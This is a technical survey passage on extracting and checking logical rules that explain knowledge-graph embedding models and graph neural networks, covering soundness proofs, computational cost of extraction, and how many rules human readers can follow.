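| x | y | Test dataset | Vector of x | Vector of y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | person(a), born in(a, b) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| a | a | person(a), born in(a, a) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| b | a | person(b), born in(b, a) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| b | b | person(b), born in(b, b) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

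The last two rows repeat the first two with the names swapped, so two calculations are enough. All the scores exceed 1.5, which proves that the rule is sound for every dataset. Without the condition "person(x)", the first test dataset would contain only born in(a, b). Both vectors would be (0, 0), the score would be 0, and the rule would be unsound.

When the network uses sums, a rule can fail if two of its variables stand for the same entity. Suppose such a network accepts a diagnosis only when there are at least two contacts with flu. A rule with two contacts, y₁ and y₂, passes the check when they are different people but fails when both are Bob. Adding y₁ ≠ y₂ to the rule excludes the failing case and makes the rule sound.

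### From sound rules to an equivalent rule set

Morris and colleagues also prove that some models are equivalent to a finite set of rules. For a monotonic network that takes maximums, with any monotonic score function, the set consists of all the sound rules of a "tree-like" form. The body of such a rule has two parts that share no variables, one describing the surroundings of x and the other the surroundings of y. Neither part extends more steps from x or y than the network has layers.

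Every prediction has a sound rule that explains it, and the proof shows how to build that rule. Suppose the network accepts (Ben, nationality, UK). For each layer, relation and coordinate, the program finds the neighbour that supplied the maximum and records the facts that lead to these neighbours from Ben and from the UK. It then replaces the names with variables. In any other dataset that matches this pattern, every number in the two vectors is at least as high as before, so the network also accepts the conclusion there.

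Only a limited number of neighbours can supply maximums, so the rules have a limited size and there are finitely many of them. For two layers of width 50 and nine relations, the limit still allows about 800,000 relation conditions in a single rule. An equivalent rule set exists in principle, but it would be too large to read, and listing all the candidates takes far too long for all but the smallest models.

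With sums, every extra neighbour can change the score, so the same argument would need infinitely many rules. The theorem for sums therefore covers only non-negative bilinear score functions, such as those of RESCAL and DistMult, in networks whose activation function σ has no upper limit. In these models, further neighbours stop affecting acceptance at some point. For example, suppose the smallest non-zero entry of a relation matrix is 0.5, the smallest non-zero number that can occur in an entity vector is 0.2, and the threshold is 3. Once a number in the head's vector reaches 30, any non-zero product containing it is at least 30 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3, which is enough for acceptance. If the product is zero, raising the head's number further makes no difference. The rules therefore need to count neighbours only up to a fixed limit, which they do with inequalities.

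### Why Ana lives in Leeds

Because the two parts of a tree-like rule are separate, the invented network above accepts every person as a resident of every place where some person was born. Ana is a person, so her first number is 1. Ben was born in Leeds, so the second number of Leeds is 1. The triple (Ana, lives in, Leeds) scores 2, and the network accepts it even though Ana was born in Porto.

This happens with all monotonic networks of this kind that take maximums. Suppose the composition rule

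born in(x, z) ∧ located in(z, y) ⇒ nationality(x, y)

is sound for such a network. Morris and colleagues point out that a more general rule must then be sound too, such as

born in(x, z₁) ∧ located in(z₂, y) ⇒ nationality(x, y).

The two middle entities no longer have to be the same. In the family knowledge base, Ana was born in a city and the UK contains a city, so the network must accept Ana as British. It must accept all four people as both British and Portuguese.

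The network computes the vectors for Ana and the UK separately. Ana's vector can record that her birthplace lies in some country, and the UK's vector can record that people were born in its cities. But when all entities start with the same vector, these two vectors don't show whether the birthplace and the UK city are the same. The rules for networks with sums also have two separate parts, so they have the same problem. Some other networks avoid it by labelling each entity with its distance from the two entities in question.

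Checking only the expected rules for soundness can therefore be misleading. A developer who finds the birthplace rule sound might conclude that the network handles nationality correctly, even though it assigns every nationality to every person.

### What the restriction costs

Morris and colleagues trained networks with two layers and 50 coordinates, with and without the restriction, and averaged the results over five runs. They used four score functions, RESCAL, DistMult, TuckER and NAM. TuckER is also bilinear but builds its relation matrices from shared parameters, while NAM uses a deep neural network. The first three datasets in the table are small benchmarks from FB15k-237, NELL and WN18RR, with test entities that do not occur in training. The other three add the consequences of known rules to WordNet data: hierarchy rules, symmetry rules, and a mixture that includes rules with negated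 conditions. Each cell shows the accuracy of the unrestricted network, then that of the monotonic one, and both networks take maximums.

| Dataset | RESCAL | DistMult | TuckER | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB237v1 | 58.8 → 91.0% | 55.6 → 81.9% | 54.4 → 90.5% | 60.5 → 64.0% |
| NELLv1 | 58.9 → 70.6% | 57.7 → 65.5% | 55.5 → 76.8% | 65.5 → 53.2% |
| WN18RRv1 | 91.5 → 95.8% | 89.8 → 91.5% | 91.8 → 92.7% | 78.6 → 74.7% |
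| WordNet, hierarchy | 92.7 → 88.6% | 89.9 → 85.1% | 93.0 → 87.5% | 92.1 → 67.9% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 96.1 → 94.3% | 96.6 → 92.3% | 96.2 → 91.3% | 95.7 → 72.2% |
| WordNet, mixture | 78.0 → 73.2% | 75.0 → 69.7% | 77.5 → 71.5% | 76.7 → 59.7% |

Apart from NAM, which usually did badly, the restriction lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points on the datasets with added rules and raised it on all three benchmarks. Morris and colleagues conclude that the restriction usually does no harm, and suggest that the unrestricted networks overfit.

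The large gains on FB237v1 call for some caution, because the unrestricted RESCAL network may simply have had too low a threshold. It accepted 96.5% of the true test triples but also 79% of the false ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was higher for the unrestricted networks in 22 of the 24 comparisons. For RESCAL on FB237v1, the restriction lowered it from 0.96 to 0.61. These areas come from the validation data, and there are none for the test data. The monotonic networks made better yes-or-no decisions on the benchmarks, but they may well be worse at ranking.

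Morris and colleagues then checked every rule with one condition.

| Dataset | Possible rules | RESCAL | DistMult | TuckER | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB237v1 | 162,000 | 4,797 | 35,366 | 8,511 | 155,348 |
| NELLv1 | 980 | 144 | 631 | 265 | 970 |
| WN18RRv1 | 405 | 52 | 97 | 65 | 202 |
| WordNet, hierarchy | 605 | 104 | 171 | 89 | 141 |
| WordNet, symmetry | 605 | 42 | 81 | 81 | 88 |
| WordNet, mixture | 605 | 31 | 143 | 22 | 354 |

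A model with more sound rules is not necessarily better. Nearly every possible rule is sound for NAM on NELLv1 because the network accepts almost every triple, including most false ones. Sound rules with two conditions outnumber shorter ones, by 6,488 to 52 for RESCAL on WN18RRv1. But a sound rule stays sound when a pointless condition is added, so many of the 6,488 are probably padded versions of the 52.

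Many individual rules are absurd too. In a random sample of rules from RESCAL on FB237v1, one says that if a language is a country's official language, then the language is a county that contains itself. The network does behave this way, so the rule reveals a fault that would not be visible from an accuracy of 91%.

The datasets with added rules measure how much of a known pattern the networks learned. For RESCAL, 60% of the hierarchy rules and 92% of the symmetry rules were sound. DistMult reached only 88% on symmetry, although it gives both directions of a triple the same score, because it can reject "married to" in both directions even when one of them is in the input dataset.

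### Taking the mean over neighbours

Many graph neural networks, including the usual form of R-GCN, take the mean over neighbours instead of the maximum or sum. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that this makes exact rules much harder to obtain, even without negative weights. Adding a neighbour can lower the mean, so these networks are not monotonic. For example, one such network assigns a property to an entity exactly when at least half of the entity's neighbours have that property. First-order logic, which includes Horn rules, cannot express "at least half", so no rule set is equivalent to that network.

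Sound Horn rules can still exist, but only very simple ones. For example, if the rule "anyone who has met a flu patient has flu" is sound for such a network, then so is "anyone who has met anyone has flu". If Alice has one contact with flu and 999 healthy ones, the mean for flu among her contacts is 0.001, but the first rule still applies, so the network must predict that she has flu. This remains true as more healthy contacts bring the mean arbitrarily close to 0. Because the network's output changes smoothly with the mean, it must also predict flu when all her contacts are healthy.

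Morris and Horrocks prove that any sound rule in the large class of monotonic rules they study follows from sound rules that mention only the entity's own properties and whether it has any neighbour of a given kind. To predict relations, they use a node for each pair of entities, and every condition must then concern the same two entities in the same order as the conclusion. This excludes symmetry and composition. On the WordNet data with symmetry rules, their networks classified 100% of test triples correctly but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules each. In the 2024 experiments, which used sums instead of means, all the symmetry rules were sound.

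Each prediction still has a sound explanation, but the explanation needs conditions that limit the number of neighbours, as in "x has two contacts, one of whom has flu, and no other contacts". On LUBM, a dataset about universities, these explanations had 25 conditions on average. The simpler rules were enough for all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions.

Removing negative weights again improved accuracy on the three benchmarks, for example from 75.2% to 93.4% on NELLv1. But it reduced accuracy from 97.1% to 91.5% on LUBM, and from 86.2% to 71.6% on data with negated conditions. One of the rules for LUBM has no conditions and concludes that everything is a publication. Publications in the data have no incoming links, so the network has to recognise them by that absence. Without negative weights, an incoming link cannot lower an entity's score for being a publication, so the network can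 accept publications only by accepting everything else too.

Rules with negation could describe networks that use such evidence. For example, a rule could include the condition "x has no incoming links". *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) matches a broad family of networks with rules of this kind.

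## The computational cost of extracting rules

An extraction program has to get predictions from the model and search for candidate rules. If the rules must match the model exactly, it also has to check each one. The computation for each task depends on different quantities, so a knowledge base with many entities can require much more computation with one method than with another.

| Task | How the count grows | Example | Count |
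|---|---|---|---|
| Get a verdict on every triple | entities² × relations | FB13 | 73 billion |
| List all chains of four relations, followed in either direction | (2 × relations)⁴ | FB15k-237 | 50 billion |
| List all single conditions that name an entity | relations × entities | FB15k-237 | 3.4 million per argument position |
| List all sets of a neuron's inputs | 2ᵏ for k inputs | 100 inputs | about 10³⁰ |
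| Fill in a rule's variables in every way | nⁿ for n variables | 4 variables | 256 |

Only the last count is small enough to search in full routinely. For the others, practical methods skip most of the possibilities. Some do this without missing any rules, but others can miss some.

### Getting verdicts from the model

The number of possible triples is the square of the number of entities times the number of relations, so doubling the entities quadruples it. FB13, with 75,043 entities and 13 relations, has about 73 billion possible triples. NELL186 has only a fifth as many entities but 186 relations, which gives 39 billion. Gusmão and colleagues therefore considered it infeasible to test every triple.

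The main obstacle is probably now searching the triples a model accepts, rather than the arithmetic of scoring them. TransE with 100 dimensions needs roughly 300 simple operations per triple, or 22 trillion for all possible triples in FB13. A current graphics processor can perform more than ten trillion per second, so scoring should take minutes even at a small fraction of that speed. RESCAL need not be much slower, because a program can multiply a head by a relation's matrix once and reuse the result for every tail. But if the model accepted just 1% of the triples, the program would have to search for paths in a graph of 730 million triples, over 2,000 times as many as in the training data.

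XKE-PRED keeps the graph small by testing only the k² combinations of nearest entities around each known triple. The number of triples it tested on FB13 can be calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| k | Triples tested | Share of all possible triples | Accepted by TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 million | 0.004% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 8.1 million | 0.011% | 20.7% |
| 7 | 15.8 million | 0.022% | 16.8% |

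The acceptance rate falls as the search widens, but TransE still accepted about 14% of the triples added between k = 3 and k = 7. It probably accepts many more triples beyond that range, all of which XKE-PRED leaves out. Finding the neighbours also adds computation, since comparing every pair of entities in FB13 takes 2.8 billion distance calculations.

Testing a random sample of possible triples is simpler, but almost all of them would be false. A sample of one million from FB13 would contain about five recorded facts, so surrogates usually learn from a mixture of recorded and corrupted triples.

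A sample also cannot rule out exceptions. If the rules and the model agree on a million randomly chosen triples, the true rate of disagreement is, with 95% confidence, below about three in a million. In FB13, that could still mean up to about 220,000 disagreements.

### Longer chains

A path can follow each relation forwards or backwards, so 13 relations give 26 choices at every step.

| Relations in the chain | FB13 | NELL186 | FB15k-237 |
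|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 676 | 138,384 | 224,676 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 51 million | 106 million |
| 4 | 456,976 | 19 billion | 50 billion |

These are the possible bodies for a single conclusion. Of the three datasets, FB13 has the most possible triples but by far the fewest possible chains.

Yang and colleagues applied their method, EmbedRule, to 373 relations and did not allow a relation to appear twice in a rule. Even without backward steps, this permits 51 million rules with two conditions and 19 billion with three. The type filter, which requires neighbouring relations to share at least one entity, left 60,020 chains of two conditions and 2,156,391 of three. If these are totals over all conclusions, the filter kept one in 860 of the shorter rules and one in 8,800 of the longer ones.

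The filter relies on recorded facts, so it can discard a good chain in a sparse knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base has no country for any city where a person was born. "Born in" and "located in" then share no city, and EmbedRule never evaluates the birthplace rule for nationality, even if the embedding model has learned it from other evidence. Conversely, a single wrong triple can let a meaningless chain through.

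Yang and colleagues also set EmbedRule's maximum distance separately for each embedding model and rule length, at values from 1.1 to 48.8. Anyone applying the method to a new model would have to choose new values, which affect how many rules EmbedRule extracts.

XKE's random walks follow only paths that occur in the graph, but they still needed the limit of four relations. This limit hardly affected FB13, where the average path in an explanation had about three relations. On NELL186 the average for XKE-TRUE was 3.86, so at least 86% of the paths had the maximum length. Longer paths might have improved the surrogate there, but long paths also appear often in explanations simply because the graph contains so many of them.

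### Naming entities

A condition such as "nationality(x, UK)" combines one relation with one entity. FB15k-237 has 237 relations and 14,541 entities, so there are 3,446,217 such conditions with the entity as the tail and the same number with it as the head. If the conclusion also names an entity, as in "nationality(x, UK) ⇒ speaks(x, English)", there are about 12 trillion possible rules with both entities as tails.

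Most of these conditions are not true of any entity, so a program can check only the ones that occur in the data. FB15k-237 has 310,116 triples, so at most 310,116 conditions can occur for each position, or 9% of the total. Skipping the rest loses no rules if a rule's conditions have to match recorded facts.

Cut-offs, such as Galárraga's minimums of two correct predictions and 10% precision, reduce the search further. Requiring at least two correct predictions can save a lot of work because adding a condition to a rule never increases its number of correct predictions. Once a rule falls below two, the program can ignore every longer version of it.

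A precision cut-off is a less safe reason to stop searching. Suppose a rule predicts that 100 people speak Welsh, and 5 of them do. Its precision is 5%, so it fails the cut-off. Adding the condition "born in Bangor" might narrow the 100 people to 6, including all 5 Welsh speakers, and raise the precision to 83%. A program that stopped at the first rule would miss the second. The minimum of two correct predictions also excludes anything the model has learned about an entity that appears in only one relevant triple.

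### Searching a neuron's inputs

Methods that extract rules from individual neurons face a different kind of growth, because the number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input. A neuron with 20 inputs has about a million such sets, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. With 100-dimensional embeddings, a head and a tail together provide 200 inputs.

If a neuron has only positive weights and fires when A and B are true, it also fires when A, B and C are true, so an extraction method does not need to test the larger set. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues describe a sound extraction method that uses orderings of this kind, but conclude that such combinatorial approaches do not scale to the size of current networks. They say interest in extraction declined as a result, until researchers began to apply it to single modules or layers.

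Restricting the form of the rule saves much more computation. Alexander and Mozer match a neuron's weights to templates, each of which describes the weights that would correspond to a particular logical expression. For expressions that use only AND or only OR, the time grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez sort the inputs by weight and test M-of-N rules on the first N of them. This is also fast, since 100 inputs give 5,050 candidate rules.

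The drawback is that the best rule of the permitted form may be a poor description. The earlier neuron, with weights 3, 3 and 2 and a threshold of 5, fires when at least two of its three inputs are true. No single AND or OR expression agrees with it on more than six of the eight possible input combinations.

### What the hardness results prove

Better programming can reduce the computation required, but there are theoretical limits. According to Zhou, Golea proved in 1996 that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and that learning rules directly from data is too. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Having a trained network therefore does not, in general, make it easy to find rules. The result concerns the worst case, so some networks and types of rule may be easier.

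Golea's result is about finding rules, while Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard it is to check a rule that has already been extracted. Checking means deciding whether a rule of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one" holds for every possible input. Wurm proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof covers rules about ranges of single inputs, rules about weighted sums of inputs, and M-of-N rules.

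The proof turns a logical formula into a network. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or B)", the network has neurons for A, B and "not A", and a neuron for each bracket that outputs 1 if the bracket is true and 0 if false. An output neuron adds the outputs of the two bracket neurons, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0.

| A | B | A or B | not A or B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
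| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" fails here because the formula is true whenever B is true. In general, the rule holds for such a network exactly when no assignment of truth values makes the formula true. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also be a fast method for deciding satisfiability.

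Anyone who has a counterexample can easily show that a rule is wrong. Once we know which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and a program can quickly solve the resulting equations. Finding the right pattern is hard because 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns.

Wurm also shows that it is at least as hard to check whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input. Plain Horn rules cannot contradict one another, because a model that accepts every triple obeys them all. Contradictions become possible when a rule set also contains rules for rejecting triples, as Galárraga's does.

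These theorems do not directly cover TransE, RESCAL or NTN, which are not ReLU networks. Some checks on embedding models are easy. In RESCAL, fixing the tail as "UK" turns the score for nationality into a dot product between the head and a fixed vector. To check "nationality(x, UK) ⇒ speaks(x, English)" for every possible head vector, a program only has to compare two fixed vectors and two thresholds. The rule will seldom pass, since the two vectors normally have to point in the same direction. Checking it for just the 14,541 existing entities in FB15k-237 takes only two scores per entity.

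### Checking rules exactly

The soundness check of Morris and colleagues avoids the worst of this difficulty because it applies only to monotonic networks, which have no negative weights. Wurm's construction needs a negative weight to build a neuron for "not A". For monotonic networks, the number of cases to check depends on the rule's variables, not the size of the network.

Substituting n made-up entities for a rule's n variables gives nⁿ cases, but many of these differ only in the entities' names. Two cases are distinct only if they differ in which variables stand for the same entity. Three variables can all stand for different entities, all stand for the same one, or have exactly two that match, which can happen in three ways, so there are 5 distinct cases instead of 27.

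| Variables | Substitutions | Distinct cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 |
| 4 | 256 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 52 |
| 6 | 46,656 | 203 |

A path rule with three conditions has four variables and so needs 15 runs of the network. Checking one short rule therefore takes little compute, and most of the total comes from the number of rules to check. Morris and colleagues checked every rule with one or two conditions on most of their datasets, but found the search for two-condition rules intractable on FB237v1. Their published counts fit the formulas 5r² for one-condition rules and 68r³ for two-condition rules, where r is the number of relations. The table uses these formulas to calculate the numbers of relations and the missing count.

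| Dataset | Relations | One condition | Two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RRv1 | 9 | 405 | 49,572 |
| WordNet with added rules | 11 | 605 | 90,508 |
| NELLv1 | 14 | 980 | 186,592 |
| FB237v1 | 180 | 162,000 | about 397 million |

At a thousand rules per second, checking the rules for FB237v1 would take 4.6 days per trained network. Morris and colleagues trained 40 monotonic networks per dataset (four score functions, two ways of combining neighbours and five random seeds), so checking all 40 for FB237v1 would take about half a year.

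The program can skip some checks without losing information. If a rule is sound, adding conditions to it cannot make it unsound, so the program can skip its longer versions. With DistMult, if a rule for r(x, y) is sound, the same body also implies r(y, x), so the second check is unnecessary. A program could also test each body once and read off all the conclusions that the network derives from it. For FB237v1, that would mean testing at most 2.2 million bodies instead of 397 million rules, which seems manageable.

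### Measured running times

Yang and colleagues timed EmbedRule and the rule miner AMIE on the same machine, which had two processors and 8 GB of memory. The hardware dates from 2014 or earlier, so the ratios between the two methods' running times are more useful than the times themselves.

| Program | Longest rules | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EmbedRule | two conditions | 2 minutes |
| EmbedRule | three conditions | 20 minutes |
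| AMIE | two conditions | 9 minutes |

EmbedRule looks more than four times as fast as AMIE for rules with two conditions, but AMIE also searched for rules that are not paths. Only 3,952 of the 46,975 two-condition rules it found were paths. EmbedRule's time also appears to leave out training the embedding. Leaving it out is fair if someone wants to explain a model that is already trained, but not if the aim is just to find rules.

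Yang and colleagues say that EmbedRule's efficiency depends on the number of relations, not the size of the knowledge base. This is true of comparing the relation embeddings, but the type filter and the final ranking of the rules by confidence still require reading the facts.

The third condition increased the number of chains 36-fold and the time tenfold. If the number of chains grew by the same factor again, a fourth condition would produce about 78 million and take roughly 11 hours on the same machine. Running times were similar for all the embedding models, although multiplying two full matrices takes far more arithmetic than adding two vectors, so most of the time probably went to other work, such as listing the chains.

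Galárraga used a newer version of AMIE, from 2020, and reports that allowing rules to name entities increased running times, but gives no figures.

### One extraction or one for every prediction

EmbedRule and XKE do most of their computation once. After XKE has fitted its weights, it can explain another prediction just by searching for paths between two entities and computing a sum. Galárraga's narrower surrogates need a new round of rule mining for each group of triples or each prediction. The table below shows the maximum number of runs for FB15k-237, which has 237 relations and 20,466 test triples. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a run takes one minute.

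| Scope | Runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Global, one per relation | 237 | 4 hours |
| Local, trying two to six groups per relation | 4,740 | 3.3 days |
| Per-instance, one per test triple | 20,466 | 2 weeks |

The local figure is high because trying two, three, four, five and six groups takes 20 runs for every relation. Explaining a single prediction takes one run with either a global or a per-instance surrogate, so the difference matters mainly for auditing a whole model.

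Explanations that depend on removing facts can take far more computation, because fully testing a removal requires retraining the embedding. Finding the most damaging set of up to four facts would take 385 retrainings with 10 candidate facts and 31,930 with 30. Kelpie avoids this by training only a new vector for the head entity and keeping everything else fixed, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the model.

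When a developer retrains a model on new facts, the old rules may no longer describe it, since even two training runs on the same facts can give different predictions. Repeating the extraction after each update is practical if it takes 20 minutes, but not if it requires an exhaustive check of 397 million rules.

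## How many rules a person can read

An extraction program can easily produce more rules than anyone will read. The amount of work for a reader depends on four sizes: the number of rules in the whole set, the number that bear on one prediction, the number of conditions in each rule, and the number of distinct terms (relations and named entities) that the reader has to know. Take this small rule set for nationality:

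- born in(x, y) ∧ located in(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z)
- parent of(y, x) ∧ nationality(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z)
- married to(x, y) ∧ nationality(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z)

The set has three rules, each with two conditions, and a reader has to know five relations to understand them all. Only the rule about birthplace applies to (Dora, nationality, UK), because the family knowledge base does not record Dora's parents or a spouse.

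The size of a rule set depends on whether you count its rules or the conditions in them. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a program called RuleFit kept 131 rules and other terms on average, and a new model kept 120 patterns and inputs. But RuleFit's rules typically had three or four conditions each, more than the new model's patterns had.

### Reading time

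The table below assumes that a person needs ten seconds to read and understand a rule. The XKE row gives the average number of rules in the explanation of one prediction, while the other rows give the number of rules in a whole rule set.

| What the person reads | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|
| XKE-TRUE, FB13 | 2.3 | 23 seconds |
| XKE-PRED, NELL186, k = 3 | 51 | 9 minutes |
| XKE-TRUE, NELL186 | 105 | 18 minutes |
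| XKE-PRED, NELL186, k = 5 or 7 | 159 | 26 minutes |
| Galárraga, ComplEx, no constants, global | 730 | 2 hours |
| EmbedRule, two and three conditions | about 5,900 | 16 hours |
| Galárraga, ComplEx, constants, global | 112,000 | 311 hours |
| Galárraga, ComplEx, constants, local | 507,000 | 1,408 hours |

The last figure is about 35 working weeks. Galárraga's 507,000 rules cover 130 relations, so even a reader interested in just one relation would have about 3,900 rules to read, which would take 11 hours.

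Gusmão and colleagues conclude that XKE produces a relatively small number of short rules. This is true on FB13, where all versions average between two and three rules per explanation. On NELL186 the rules are still short, averaging fewer than four relations, but there are too many for a reader to check one prediction quickly. The published averages count only rules with a weight greater than zero. If this leaves out negative weights, more rules contribute to XKE's sum than the table shows. With k = 7, NELL186 examples with at least one path have about 650 paths on average.

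### Working out the model's answer

Reading rules is easier than using them. An explanation is simulatable if a person can use it to work out the model's answer for a given input. To test whether the three nationality rules are simulatable, a researcher could show someone the rules and the recorded facts, then ask them to predict whether the model accepts (Dora, nationality, UK).

With plain Horn rules, a person can answer "accept" as soon as they find one rule that applies. To answer "reject", they have to check that no rule applies, so the size of the whole set matters even for a single prediction, unless a program picks out the relevant rules.

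A simulation test needs to separate people's prior knowledge from what they learn from the explanation. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes one with 20 texts from each of two datasets. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. The models classified about 80–90% of the chosen texts correctly, so someone who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer would usually predict the model's output correctly. The first round makes it possible to allow for this.

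High fidelity doesn't guarantee simulatability. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted how a model would classify time series, using heatmaps meant to show which parts mattered. Only some participants did well, even when the heatmaps were fully correct. Moderate errors in the heatmaps reduced accuracy, but further errors made little difference. The results may differ for rules, but a fidelity score cannot replace a test on people.

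### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured the effects of different kinds of explanation size separately. They wrote if-then rules about the food preferences of imaginary aliens, and parallel rules about medicines for them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing a fact would change the answer. The explanations had between 2 and 10 lines and up to five "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that recur in several rules. The researchers named each combination in some explanations and wrote it out every time in others.

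The table shows the estimated effect on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more recurring combination | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Writing combinations out instead of naming them | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

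The effects of recurring combinations and of naming them were statistically clear for both food and medicine. The effects of lines and terms were clear for only one, and the effect of repetition was clear for neither. A new concept thus seems to slow a reader much more than another line does. The exact figures are less certain. An earlier version of the experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), estimated the effect of length at 3.3 and 3.8 seconds, but it also found that naming concepts slowed people down.

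None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they left out people who failed the practice questions, which reduced the 900 recruits to 367. The results therefore apply to capable readers given at most ten lines and a few definitions. One second per line is a low estimate for reading a rule properly, because participants could skim for the line that applied. Even at that speed, reading 507,000 rules would take 141 hours.

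The type of question also mattered. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes when deciding whether a changed fact would change the answer than when predicting a recommendation. Developers debugging a model often need to answer the first kind of question.

### The form of the rules

Lage and colleagues also review a credit-scoring experiment from *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011). People preferred decision tables, which lay out combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid, and were more accurate with them than with the other formats. The same logic can therefore be easier to use in one format than in another.

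In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as logical rules or as a weighted score. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the weights were not whole numbers, which made the score look more complex, people behaved much as they did with the rules. A format that seems easy may encourage people to trust a model too readily.

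Preferences also depend on the reader. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, simplified models that predict loan defaults and fraud, and showed 36 people four versions:

- a formula that multiplies a few inputs, each raised to a power
- a rule that lists which inputs must be high or low
- a scorecard that gives points for each condition
- a tally that counts the conditions met

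People with a background in finance or risk chose the high-or-low rule in 57% of cases and one of the two point-based versions in 29%. AI researchers chose them in 18% and 72% of cases, respectively. The point-based versions were much worse at predicting defaults and fraud, but participants did not know this. Participants correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers, but this is much easier than combining all the conditions to work out the model's answer.

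### Is seven the limit?

These experiments do not support a fixed limit on the number of rules. Lage and colleagues tested only 2, 5 and 10 lines, and found that each extra line added a little time, with no clear drop in accuracy. A practical limit would also depend on the task. Someone auditing a medical system might accept 26 minutes per explanation, but someone checking hundreds of predictions a day could not.

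A person reading rules has them on the page and doesn't need to remember them all, so the limit people sometimes cite, "seven plus or minus two", may not apply. It comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. What counts as one item also depends on what the reader knows. In an example from Lage and colleagues, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to some people and three to anyone who recognises the three American agencies. Similarly, "born in, then located in" may be two items for one reader and the single idea "country of birth" for another.

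### Are shorter rules more convincing?

Shorter rules take less time to read, but people don't always find them more convincing. In *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025), three annotators rated how logical 100 Freebase rules were on a scale from 1 to 3. Rules with two conditions averaged 2.62, and rules with one averaged 2.50. The difference is small, and the longer rules were not extended versions of the shorter ones, so length may not be the cause. An extra condition can also make a rule more accurate by excluding exceptions, in which case people are right to find the longer rule more convincing.

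Lage and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Lombrozo found in 2007 that people prefer explanations that are both simple and probable, while Allahyari and Lavesson found in 2011 that larger models are sometimes easier to interpret. Bussone and colleagues found in 2015 that very detailed explanations in medical decision support increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations avoided this but reduced trust. How convincing people find an explanation is therefore a poor measure of whether it has the right length or is faithful to the model.

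### Why weighted rules are hard to read one by one

The conclusion of a plain Horn rule follows whenever its conditions hold, whatever the other rules are, but a weighted rule only adds to a sum, so its effect depends on the rest of the sum. XKE's explanation for the religion of Francis II gives a weight of 2.456 to a rule about his parents. Alone, this rule would raise the probability of acceptance from 73% to 97%. When the two rules about his spouse already apply, it raises the probability only from 99.2% to 99.9%.

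Many small weights can also add up to outweigh a large one. Suppose an explanation has 159 rules and a bias of zero. One rule has a weight of 3, and the other 158 have a weight of −0.02 each. The small weights add up to −3.16, so the total is −0.16 and the surrogate rejects the triple. A reader who looked only at the rule with the weight of 3 would expect the surrogate to accept the triple.

Rules that usually apply together are even harder to interpret. Suppose a surrogate predicts nationality from a person's country of birth and country of residence, and in the training examples these two conditions always hold together or not at all. The following three sets of weights then fit equally well:

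| Weight for birth | Weight for residence | Total if both hold | Total if only residence holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three surrogates behave identically on the training examples and differ only for people who live outside their country of birth. Someone who saw the weights 3 and −1 might still conclude that living in a country counts against having its nationality. With thousands of overlapping rules, nobody could find such combinations by reading the rules one at a time.

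### Making a rule set smaller

The simplest remedy is to keep only the rules with the largest weights. In XKE, leaving out rules changes the total by at most the sum of their absolute weights. Lumadjeng and colleagues derive a similar limit for their financial models. Without the two spouse rules, the total for Francis II falls from 7.332 to 3.473, and XKE still accepts the triple. But leaving out 150 rules with an average weight of 0.05 could lower the total by 7.5, enough to reverse the verdict.

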